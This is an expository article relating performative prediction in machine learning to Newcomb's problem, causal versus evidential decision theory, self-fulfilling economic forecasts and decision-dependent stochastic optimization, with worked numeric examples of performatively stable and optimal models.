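# Performative Prediction and Performative Reinforcement Learning as Newcomb-like Problems

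## Predictions that change their own outcomes, and Newcomb's problem

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictive models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. In the standard example, a bank estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default and charges a higher interest rate to those it considers riskier. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate. When the bank later compares its estimates with the repayment records, these defaults look like correct predictions, though the model helped to cause them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case of this kind and builds the mathematical framework that the field now uses. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026)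 explains. A "performative utterance" is a sentence that does something when someone says it, such as "I promise".

The bank's estimate is partly self-fulfilling, because acting on it moves the outcome toward the prediction. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. His example was a run on a bank, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts. Writers on machine learning use the phrase more loosely. If a video site displays a clip prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count this as self-fulfilling too in a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023).

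Other predictions are self-defeating because acting on them moves the outcome away from what was predicted. When a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. In a 1928 thesis cited by *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem makes accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. A self-defeating prediction can still be useful. If a crime forecast sends police to an area and they deter the crime, the forecast looks wrong in the records because it helped prevent the crime. In both kinds of case, comparing predictions with later outcomes doesn't separate how well the model captured the situation from how much its predictions changed it.

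### From a fixed distribution to a distribution map

A predictive model predicts an outcome y from the known features x of a case, such as an applicant's income and past debts. Its parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine what it predicts from given features, and training the model means choosing θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on a single case z = (x, y). A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome.

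Ordinary supervised learning assumes that cases come from some probability distribution D, and looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on it:

Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z is drawn from D.

D stays the same here whichever model the learner picks. This assumption is harmless for a model that predicts tomorrow's weather, but it is false for the bank. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Readers who know causal inference can think of D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ and lets the rest of the world respond.

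Made-up figures can illustrate the map. Suppose the bank lends to one group of similar applicants, and its model is a single number θ, the probability of default it forecasts for everyone in the group. The bank uses θ to set the interest rate, and D(θ) is the resulting population, in which the share of defaulters is 0.06 + 0.4θ. A forecast of 20% leads to a default rate of 14%, while a forecast of 10% leads to a default rate of exactly 10%. If the bank forecasts no defaults and charges its lowest rate, 6% still default. If the 0.4 were zero, the forecast would not affect the default rate, and the problem would be the ordinary one.

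The map simplifies in two ways. It has no memory, so the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, which leaves out borrowers who take years to adjust or who remember the bank's previous policy. It also leaves out every other reason data might drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend this simplicity as a virtue and note that researchers have since extended the framework in many directions. A harder problem in practice is that the bank generally does not know its map. It sees the default rate under the model it deployed and has to guess what the rate would be under any other.

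### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued since 1969 about a similar problem, in which the circumstances already reflect what the chooser will do. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. Nozick restated it for a general audience in Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A predictor with an excellent record has set out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The predictor has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Knowing all this, you may take the opaque box alone or take both.

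| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box compares average payoffs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, a cutoff that many of the magazine's readers worked out and sent in.

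The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing leaves you $1,000 better off in either case, so decision theorists say that it dominates. People who accept this argument expect to get only $1,000, but still think two-boxing is the right choice.

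The two arguments rest on two general theories of rational choice. Under both, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how good its possible outcomes are, but the theories use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state of the world *given that* the agent performs the act. Since taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, the theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the state *would hold if* the agent performed the act, and counts only what the act can influence. The act has no effect on the probability q that the million is in the box, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes.

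Nozick's main argument against the evidential reasoning was a medical story. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also inclines them toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since a career cannot change who someone's father was. But he allowed that whatever makes the medical case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, and he thought that anyone who offers a parallel should explain the difference.

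One-boxers reply that they end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality, so ending up rich does not show which choice was rational. Some defenders of evidential theory have tried to avoid the dispute. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who already knows the beliefs and desires behind the choice learns nothing further about the prediction from the choice itself, so evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. Critics answer that real agents may lack that self-knowledge.

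People have never agreed on whether to take one box or two. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's column, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Professional philosophers lean the other way. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 39% of 1,071 respondents in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one.

### When the predictor knows the policy

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees a single act, which is impossible if the agent decides by tossing a coin that nobody can predict. Nozick therefore stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects a random choice. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues instead assume that the predictor knows the agent's policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. They consider this version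 more realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly on each occasion while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

In their version the payoffs shrink to 10 for the opaque box, when it is full, and 5 for the other. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The opaque box is then full with probability p. On any given occasion one-boxing is worth 10p on average and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5, so two-boxing is the better action by 5, whatever the policy. Now average over both actions to get the value of the policy as a whole:

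p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

This rises with p. The best policy is always to take one box, and that policy consists entirely of choosing the worse action.

A driving example from Bell and colleagues makes the arithmetic more intuitive. A company wants to know whether its self-driving car should drive carefully or aggressively, so it has the car pick a style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same every day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, and careful driving looks clearly better. The company then deploys a whole fleet that always drives carefully. People read about the cars or meet them on the road, learn that they always give way, and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer and some of the safety gain disappears. Observers have reported human drivers bullying timid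 autonomous cars on real roads. The experiment measured the value of careful *actions* while other drivers' expectations stayed fixed, but the company deployed a careful *policy*, which changed those expectations. Giving way corresponds to two-boxing because it is the better choice at any one junction, but other drivers take advantage of a car known to do it.

The same holds for any deployed model whose behaviour other people have learned. Someone who knows roughly how a recommendation system works may skip a cat video they would have enjoyed, because they don't want a month of cat videos. That viewer is responding to the system's general rule and hardly at all to the single recommendation. In such cases, the model's parameters θ play the role of the policy, and the map D(θ) describes how the world responds to it.

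A company that deploys a driving policy moves first and causes the response, whereas in Newcomb's problem your choice comes too late to affect the prediction. A causal decision theorist can therefore count the response among the consequences of deploying the policy, and so agrees with the evidential theorist about which policy to deploy. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, while still holding that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are filled.

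*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) compares what a whole population would earn if everyone followed evidential decision theory with what it would earn if everyone followed causal decision theory. In its model, the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows, for instance through body language or brain activity. Suppose that switching the population from evidential to causal theory raises the probability of a two-box forecast by Δ. Causal agents then earn more only if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand with the usual payoffs. If the theory has no effect on the forecast, causal agents earn exactly $1,000 more.

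The disagreement mostly disappears when someone chooses a policy in advance, but it returns when they optimize against responses that are already in place. An engineer who fits a new credit model to last year's repayment records treats those records as settled before the choice, much as the two-boxer treats the boxes.

A second puzzle has no satisfying answer even for someone who treats the predictions as fixed. In *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a man knows that he will die tomorrow if and only if Death's appointment book correctly states which city he will be in. Death wrote the book weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. Whether the man stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, his choice is strong evidence that the appointment is in that city.

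A causal theorist who decides to take both boxes still thinks that choice is best after deciding, which makes it ratifiable. But the man in Damascus wants to change his mind whichever city he chooses, unless he can decide by a coin toss that Death cannot predict.

The bank's problem is less extreme than the man's, and the earlier figures show why it is difficult. Suppose the bank scores forecasts by squared error. When it forecasts 10%, 10% of its borrowers default, and no other forecast does better on those records. Its expected loss is 0.09, while a forecast of zero would score 0.10. But if the bank deployed the forecast of zero, it would charge everyone its lowest rate, only 6% would default, and the expected loss would be 0.06. The 10% forecast is called performatively stable, and the forecast of zero is called performatively optimal, even though it is false that nobody will default.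 This raises the question of whether the bank should judge a model on the data it already has or on the data the model will bring about.

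## Two standards for a self-affecting model: stable and optimal

Perdomo and colleagues define both standards with one function, which takes the deployed model and the scored model as separate inputs. The *decoupled performative risk* is the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that deploying model θ produces:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over cases z from D(θ).

The first input to DPR determines the data, and the second determines the predictions. When both are the same model θ, DPR gives the *performative risk*, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), which is the bank's loss after it deploys θ and its borrowers respond.

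In the bank example the default rate is 0.06 + 0.4θ. With squared error, three possible forecasts give these values of DPR:

| Deployed forecast | Resulting default rate | Loss of the 0% forecast | Loss of the 10% forecast | Loss of the 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.124 |

Each row compares forecasts on the same data. The diagonal entries, from 0.060 at the top left to 0.124 at the bottom right, are the forecasts' scores on the data they produce.

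A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss in its own row:

DPR(θₛ, θₛ) ≤ DPR(θₛ, θ) for every θ.

A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss on the diagonal:

DPR(θₒ, θₒ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set the two conditions side by side in this way, though they put the scored model first. The conditions differ only in the data used to evaluate the rival models. A stable model beats its rivals on the data it has produced, while an optimal model beats them when each rival is evaluated on the data that rival produces.

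The bank's optimal forecast, 0%, isn't stable. On the data it produces, it scores 0.060, while a 10% forecast would score 0.058 and a 6% forecast would do better still. An analyst who saw only that row would advise the bank to replace the 0% forecast, even though it is optimal.

Deploying a model reveals one row of the table. That is enough to check whether the model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires the diagonal entries of all the other rows, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out.

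In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. The two are guaranteed to coincide when the model does not influence the data, because the data distribution is then the same whichever model is deployed.

### Fitting the data and steering it

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, split the performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = (PR(θ) − the lowest loss in θ's row) + the lowest loss in θ's row.

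The bracketed part is the model's shortfall, the amount by which the best-fitting model would beat it on its own data. A stable model has a shortfall of zero, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses a gap of this kind to measure how close a model, or a random mixture of models, is to being stable. The remaining part, which stability does not limit, is the loss that even the best-fitting model would have, so it measures how hard the data are to predict.

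A model can reach a low loss by fitting the data well or by producing data that are easy to fit. Lowering the loss by changing the data is called steering.

With squared error and a yes-or-no outcome the split takes a familiar form. If the outcome has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The term (p − q)² is the forecast's error, and p(1 − p) is the outcome's unpredictability, which is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The bank's 10% forecast has no error and an unpredictability of 0.09. Its 0% forecast has an error of 0.0036 but an unpredictability of only 0.0564, so its total is lower, at 0.06.

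### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Before each toss the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model has one parameter θ and gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θX. The true probability is

0.5 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. The case X = −1 mirrors the case X = 1, so it is enough to follow X = 1, where the model forecasts 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ.

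A stable model has to forecast the probability that holds once it is in use. Setting 0.5 + θ equal to 0.7 + 0.2θ gives θ = 0.25, or in general θₛ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal model, one writes out the performative risk,

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and minimizes it, which gives θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. The table compares these models with θ = 0.2, which would be right if forecasts had no influence.

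| Model | Forecast | True probability | Squared error of the forecast | Unpredictability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (θ = 0.2) | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.333) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model forecasts heads with a probability of 83%, which is almost seven percentage points too high. It still has the lowest loss because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the loss and doesn't mean that the forecast matches the actual chance of heads.

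A small step away from the stable model shows why exaggeration reduces the loss. If θ rises from 0.25 to 0.26, the forecast becomes wrong by 0.008, which adds only 0.00006 to the squared error. The same step reduces the unpredictability by about 0.001, roughly sixteen times as much. Near the best fit, small errors add very little loss, while the benefit of moving the data grows in proportion to the step.

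The same reasoning applies beyond coins. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) write the slope of the performative risk as the sum of two terms, one for the change in predictions and one for the change in data. At a stable model in the interior of the allowed range, the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, so some small change to the model would lower the performative risk.

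The optimal forecast can also understate the probability instead of exaggerating it. If ε is −0.2, the coin's forecasts are self-defeating, since a confident forecast pushes the probability back toward one half. The stable model forecasts 0.667 and is correct. The optimal model forecasts only 0.643 when the true probability is 0.671, because a forecast closer to one half leaves more of the coin's natural bias intact.

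Only the optimal forecast depends on which outcomes the deployer prefers. Suppose a lender profits from penalty fees and subtracts 1 from its loss for every default. This lowers every entry in a row of the bank's table by the same amount, so the best forecast in each row stays the same and the stable forecast is still 10%. But the diagonal changes, and the optimal forecast moves from zero to 30%, at which 18% of borrowers default. If a lender wanted fewer defaults and added a penalty for them instead, the stable forecast would still be 10%. Miller and colleagues conclude more generally that retraining is unaffected by any part of the loss that depends only on the data.

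### A bound on the distance between them

In the coin example the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one:

distance between θₛ and θₒ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The three constants limit different things:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models are a distance d apart in their parameters, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
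- L_z limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the data, with the model held fixed.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters change. If γ is positive the loss is called strongly convex, and on any fixed data a model at distance d from the best one has a loss at least γd²/2 higher.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable and the optimal model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. But by definition, the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching from the stable model's data to its own must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. The two distributions are at most εd apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by d gives the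 bound.

For the coin, γ is 2 and ε is 0.2. L_z is 1 if θ stays between 0 and 0.5, which keeps the forecasts between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. The argument also shows that the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal model's by at most L_zεd, which is at most 0.04 here. The actual difference is 0.004.

If a model influences the data weakly and the loss is sharply curved, a stable model is a good substitute for an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues saw this in a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their financial features to look creditworthy. At low sensitivity, retraining settled close to the optimum. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), which studies a robust version of the problem, describes the gap between stable and optimal models as intrinsic to the problem and independent of the algorithm.

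### When the stable model is the worst one

The bound is useful only if it is smaller than the range of models under consideration. Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which the bound rules out none of the models and the stable model has the highest performative risk.

The data consist of a single number z, which always equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. If the deployed model is θ, then z = 0.75θ, and the model that minimizes the loss on this data is 0.75θ. Only θ = 0 reproduces itself, so it is the only stable model. The performative risk is

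PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ².

The performative risk is zero at the stable model and negative everywhere else. It is lowest at the ends of the range, so the optimal models are −1 and 1, each with a risk of −0.25.

Suppose the learner starts at the optimal model, θ = 1. It observes z = 0.75 and refits to θ = 0.75, then to 0.5625, and so on toward θ = 0, the worst model. As intended, each new model fits the current data better than the one it replaces, but the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then to −0.08, and eventually to zero.

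In this example L_z is 1, so the bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models is 2 × 1 × 0.75/1 = 1.5. Every model in the range is within 1 of the stable one, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them as the optimal model. Widening the range of θ can also make the difference in loss between the two models as large as one likes. If θ could range from −20 to 20, the stable model's loss would be 100 higher than the optimal model's.

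The loss function looks odd, and rewriting it shows what it does. With β = γ = 1 it equals

½(z − θ)² − ½z².

The squared error falls as the model fits the data better, and the −½z² term lowers the loss as the data move away from zero, whatever the model predicts. Like the lender's penalty fees, this second term does not affect which model is stable. Without it, the stable model at zero would also be optimal.

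Ordinary squared error can also produce this reversal. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic use the biased coin with μ = 0, so that the coin is fair unless a forecast influences it. Suppose the influence is strong, with ε = 0.75. The stable model always forecasts 50%, which is exactly right, but its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any model whose forecasts stay between 0 and 1. A model that forecasts certain heads when X = 1 and certain tails when X = −1 influences the coin enough to be right seven times in eight, which gives it a loss of 0.125.

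Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears their ideas confirmed but can't tell whether they would hold up elsewhere. Their most extreme example is a random quantity whose average always equals the model's prediction. Every prediction is then correct on average, so every model is stable, and stability gives no guidance for choosing among them. But the spread of outcomes grows with the prediction, so only the model that predicts zero is optimal.

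### When the performative risk is convex

If the stable model can be this bad, a deployer may want to minimize the performative risk directly. This is much easier if the performative risk is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. A downhill search on a convex function can't get stuck in a local dip above the true minimum.

A convex loss doesn't guarantee this, because θ affects the performative risk through both the predictions and the data. In the fair-coin example, the loss is strongly convex in θ, but the performative risk is concave.

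With a single parameter and smooth functions, the curvature of the performative risk is a sum:

curvature of PR = A + 2B + C.

C is the curvature of DPR as the scored model varies, and it is at least γ. A is the curvature as the deployed model varies. B is the interaction between them, which describes how changing the data alters the slope of the loss. If β limits how fast that slope changes per unit of change in the data, then B can't be below −εβ. So if A isn't negative, the curvature of PR is at least γ − 2εβ, and the performative risk is convex whenever

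ε ≤ γ/(2β).

Miller and colleagues proved this for any number of parameters. Their counterexample shows that the threshold can't be raised in general. In that example, A is zero and the curvature is exactly γ − 2εβ, which is −0.5 when ε = 0.75.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge for sensitivity ε up to γ/β, which is twice this threshold. When ε lies between the two values, convergence is not evidence that the resulting model is good. The counterexample and the fair coin both have sensitivities in that interval.

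The requirement that A not be negative is called *mixture dominance*. It concerns two sources of data that can be defined for any two models. The first is the data produced by deploying a model whose parameters are a weighted average of the two models' parameters. The second is a mixture, with the same weights, of the data each model would produce separately. Mixture dominance requires that no fixed model has a higher expected loss on the first than on the second.

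The bank example satisfies this condition with equality. Forecasts of 0% and 20% lead to default rates of 6% and 14%. An even mixture of those two populations has a default rate of 10%, which is also the rate that results from deploying the average forecast of 10%. The same holds for any yes-or-no outcome whose probability is a linear function of the parameters.

Mixture dominance is a demanding condition when the response is curved. Suppose the default rate rises slowly at low forecasts and steeply at high ones. The average of two forecasts then produces fewer defaults than a mixture of the populations that the two forecasts produce separately. Fewer defaults mean a lower squared error for a fixed forecast that is below one half, but a higher error for one that is above. So if forecasts on both sides of one half are allowed, mixture dominance fails whichever way the response curves. The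 performative risk may still be convex, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

In some problems the performative risk is convex no matter how strongly the model influences the data. These problems involve *location-scale families*, in which the model shifts and stretches a fixed distribution by amounts linear in its parameters. Miller and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that discourages people from voting and so shifts the final margin. In the loan simulation, too, applicants shift their features by a fixed multiple of the model's weights.

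Linear shifts let A be positive as well as non-negative, provided the loss is strongly convex in the data. If γ_z measures that convexity and the model shifts the data by ε per unit of θ, then A is at least γ_zε², and the curvature of the performative risk is at least

γ − 2εβ + γ_zε².

The harmful term grows in proportion to ε, but the new term grows in proportion to ε², so the new term is larger once ε is large enough. For the squared error ½(z − θ)², all three constants are 1 and the expression becomes (1 − ε)², which is never negative.

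Miller and colleagues' counterexample is also a location family, since θ only shifts z. This doesn't help, because its loss is linear in z, so γ_z is zero. The loss's −½z² term, which rewards distant data, cancels the curvature that squared error would have supplied. The loan simulation's logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, also isn't strongly convex in the applicants' features, so convexity is guaranteed only below the original threshold.

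A convex performative risk makes the optimal model easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that the stable model is close to optimal. Suppose outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast θ, their standard deviation equals θ, and the loss is half the squared error. The performative risk is then convex. The only stable forecast is 10, the average outcome, and its performative risk is 50. The optimal forecast is 5. It is 5 below the average outcome, but it halves the standard deviation, which reduces the performative risk to 25.

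## Fixed-point forecasts in economics and decision-dependent uncertainty in optimization

Both standards, stability and optimality, have older counterparts outside machine learning. Economists looked for stable forecasts when they asked whether a forecast can still come true after it is published. Researchers in mathematical optimization asked how to plan when a decision changes the probabilities of outcomes, and they looked directly for the optimal decision. The two lines of work developed largely separately, but economists studying government policy in the 1970s encountered the difference between stability and optimality.

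### Morgenstern's objection

In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service forecast the business cycle from curves labelled A, B and C. Morgenstern wrote his 1928 book on forecasting during a stay at Harvard. According to Walter Friedman's history *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern objected to such forecasting because he thought the economy was too complex to follow regular patterns. He also argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

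Ludwig von Mises argued in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that if people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing the other is doing the same, and Morgenstern saw no way to end this chain of guesses. Holmes is in much the same position as the man in Damascus, since any plan he settles on is a bad one if Moriarty has foreseen it. Morgenstern returned to the example in his 1944 book on game theory with John von Neumann, where the solution is for both men to choose at random.

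According to Antholz's *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland* (2006), Morgenstern's pessimism shaped German economics for decades, and the first journal article to check German forecasts against the results appeared only in 1967. The research institutes had forecast growth of 2% to 3.5% for that year, but output fell by 0.5%. A miss like that doesn't show that a forecast defeated itself, because forecasters can simply fail to see a recession coming.

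### A forecast that comes true after its announcement

Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction will come true despite this effect.

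Take an election poll, with invented numbers. A candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters sympathize with whoever is behind, so each percentage point by which a published poll puts her above 50% costs her half a point. If the pollster announces a share p, her actual share is

R(p) = 0.56 − 0.5(p − 0.5).

Suppose a pollster privately forecasts that a candidate will win 56% of the vote. If the pollster publishes that forecast, the candidate wins 53%. Announcing 53% instead would give the candidate 54.5%, but announcing 54% would produce a result of 54%, matching the forecast.

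A correct announcement also exists for much more complicated reactions. The proof in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey assumes only that the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and that the reaction R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The gap R(p) − p between the outcome and the announcement can't be negative at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and can't be positive at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p, where R(p) = p. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

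The theorem guarantees that a correct announcement exists, and nothing more. Suppose voters prefer a winner, so that each point above 50% in the poll *gains* the candidate half a point. The correct announcement is then 62%, and publishing it adds six points to her vote. (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about how strong either effect is in real elections.)

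There can also be several correct announcements. If voters in a close race want to back the winner strongly enough, announcing 40% might produce 40% and announcing 60% might produce 60%. The pollster can then choose the winner and be right either way. In Mises's boom, by contrast, if people always sell before the announced date, the only forecast that can come true is that the boom ends today.

### When the reaction jumps

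The proof relies on the candidate's vote share varying continuously with the announced forecast. Suppose instead that some of her supporters stay at home whenever the poll puts her above 50%. If she gets 53% of the vote after any announcement of 50% or less, and 47% after any higher one, no announcement comes true.

Reactions of this kind are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. Two students with almost identical forecasts get different treatment if the threshold falls between them.

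In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected more broadly that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things like choices, so Simon's proof was invalid. A person either votes for a candidate or doesn't. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting probabilities instead. *Fixed points and free will* points out that the theorem applies to these if people choose partly at random and their probabilities vary continuously with the announcement. The problem is also small in a large electorate whose members change their minds at different points, because the result moves by one vote at a time and some announcement is at most one vote off. Discreteness is therefore a serious problem only when many people react at the same threshold.

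Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version. The two positions are compatible, since Jordan showed only that a correct prediction can fail to exist.

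### Why the early replies needed only one standard

In the poll example, the announcement fully determines the result, so a correct forecast has zero error and is optimal as well as stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name this as one of the differences between the economists' problem and the machine-learning one. A machine-learning model may be unable to predict perfectly even when its predictions are not published, and in that case a stable model can have a higher error than another model.

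*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that the two standards can lead to different forecasts in economics. It studies a forecaster whose forecast guides a policymaker, and who accounts for the policymaker's reaction to be as accurate as possible. The resulting forecast is generally biased, because the forecaster accepts some bias to reduce variance.

In a made-up example, inflation will be 6% if the central bank does nothing, but the bank reads the forecast and tightens policy in response. For each point of forecast inflation, a strict bank lowers actual inflation by one point and a lax bank doesn't lower it at all. The forecaster thinks the bank is equally likely to be strict or lax.

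- A forecast of 4% leads to inflation of 2% or 6%. The average is 4%, so the forecast is unbiased, and it is stable. Its mean squared error is 4.
- A forecast of 3.6% leads to inflation of 2.4% or 6%. The average is 4.2%, so the forecast is too low, but its mean squared error is only 3.6.

The lower forecast provokes a weaker reaction, so the forecaster has less to be uncertain about. If the forecaster knew how strict the bank was, there would be an exactly correct forecast and no reason to lower it.

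### Probabilities that depend on the decision

A *stochastic program* is an optimization problem with uncertain quantities in it. In its standard form, a planner chooses a decision x to minimize the expected cost over a list of scenarios s,

sum over s of p(s) × cost(x, s),

and the probabilities p(s) are the same whatever the planner does. This suits an electricity company that plans around the weather. It doesn't suit an authority deciding whether to reinforce a bridge, since the whole point of reinforcement is to make collapse less likely. Under *decision-dependent uncertainty* the planner replaces p(s) with p(s; x), so that x affects both the costs and the odds.

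Suppose reinforcing the bridge costs $2 million and a collapse costs $50 million. The bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing as it stands and a 2% chance once reinforced. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | If the chance of collapse is 10% | If the chance of collapse is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge alone | 5 | 1 |
| Reinforce it | 7 | 3 |

The authority should reinforce the bridge, because its decision determines which column it ends up in. The cost is $3 million if it reinforces and $5 million if it doesn't. Leaving the bridge alone is $2 million cheaper within each column, just as taking both boxes is $1,000 better within each column of Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential decision theory agree here because the reinforcement causes the lower risk.

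A planner who took the probability from past records and treated it as fixed would never reinforce the bridge. Leaving it alone is therefore the only stable decision, even though reinforcing it would be better. Examples like this gave optimization researchers little reason to be interested in stability, and they included the decision's full effect in the objective from the start.

Letting decisions change the probabilities makes a problem harder to solve. If each of 30 road links can fail or survive, there are over a billion combinations, and the probability of each one is a product of 30 terms that depend on the planner's decisions. An objective built from these products is generally not convex. In 1998 Tore Jonsbråten, Roger Wets and David Woodruff identified a manageable class of problems with decision-dependent random elements and gave a procedure for solving them. In these problems,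 the planner's decisions control the discovery of information, as when an oil company learns the size of a field by drilling there. Later reviews, such as one by Lars Hellemo, Paul Barton and Asgeir Tomasgard in 2018, separate this class from problems in which decisions change the probabilities themselves. Performative prediction belongs to the second group.

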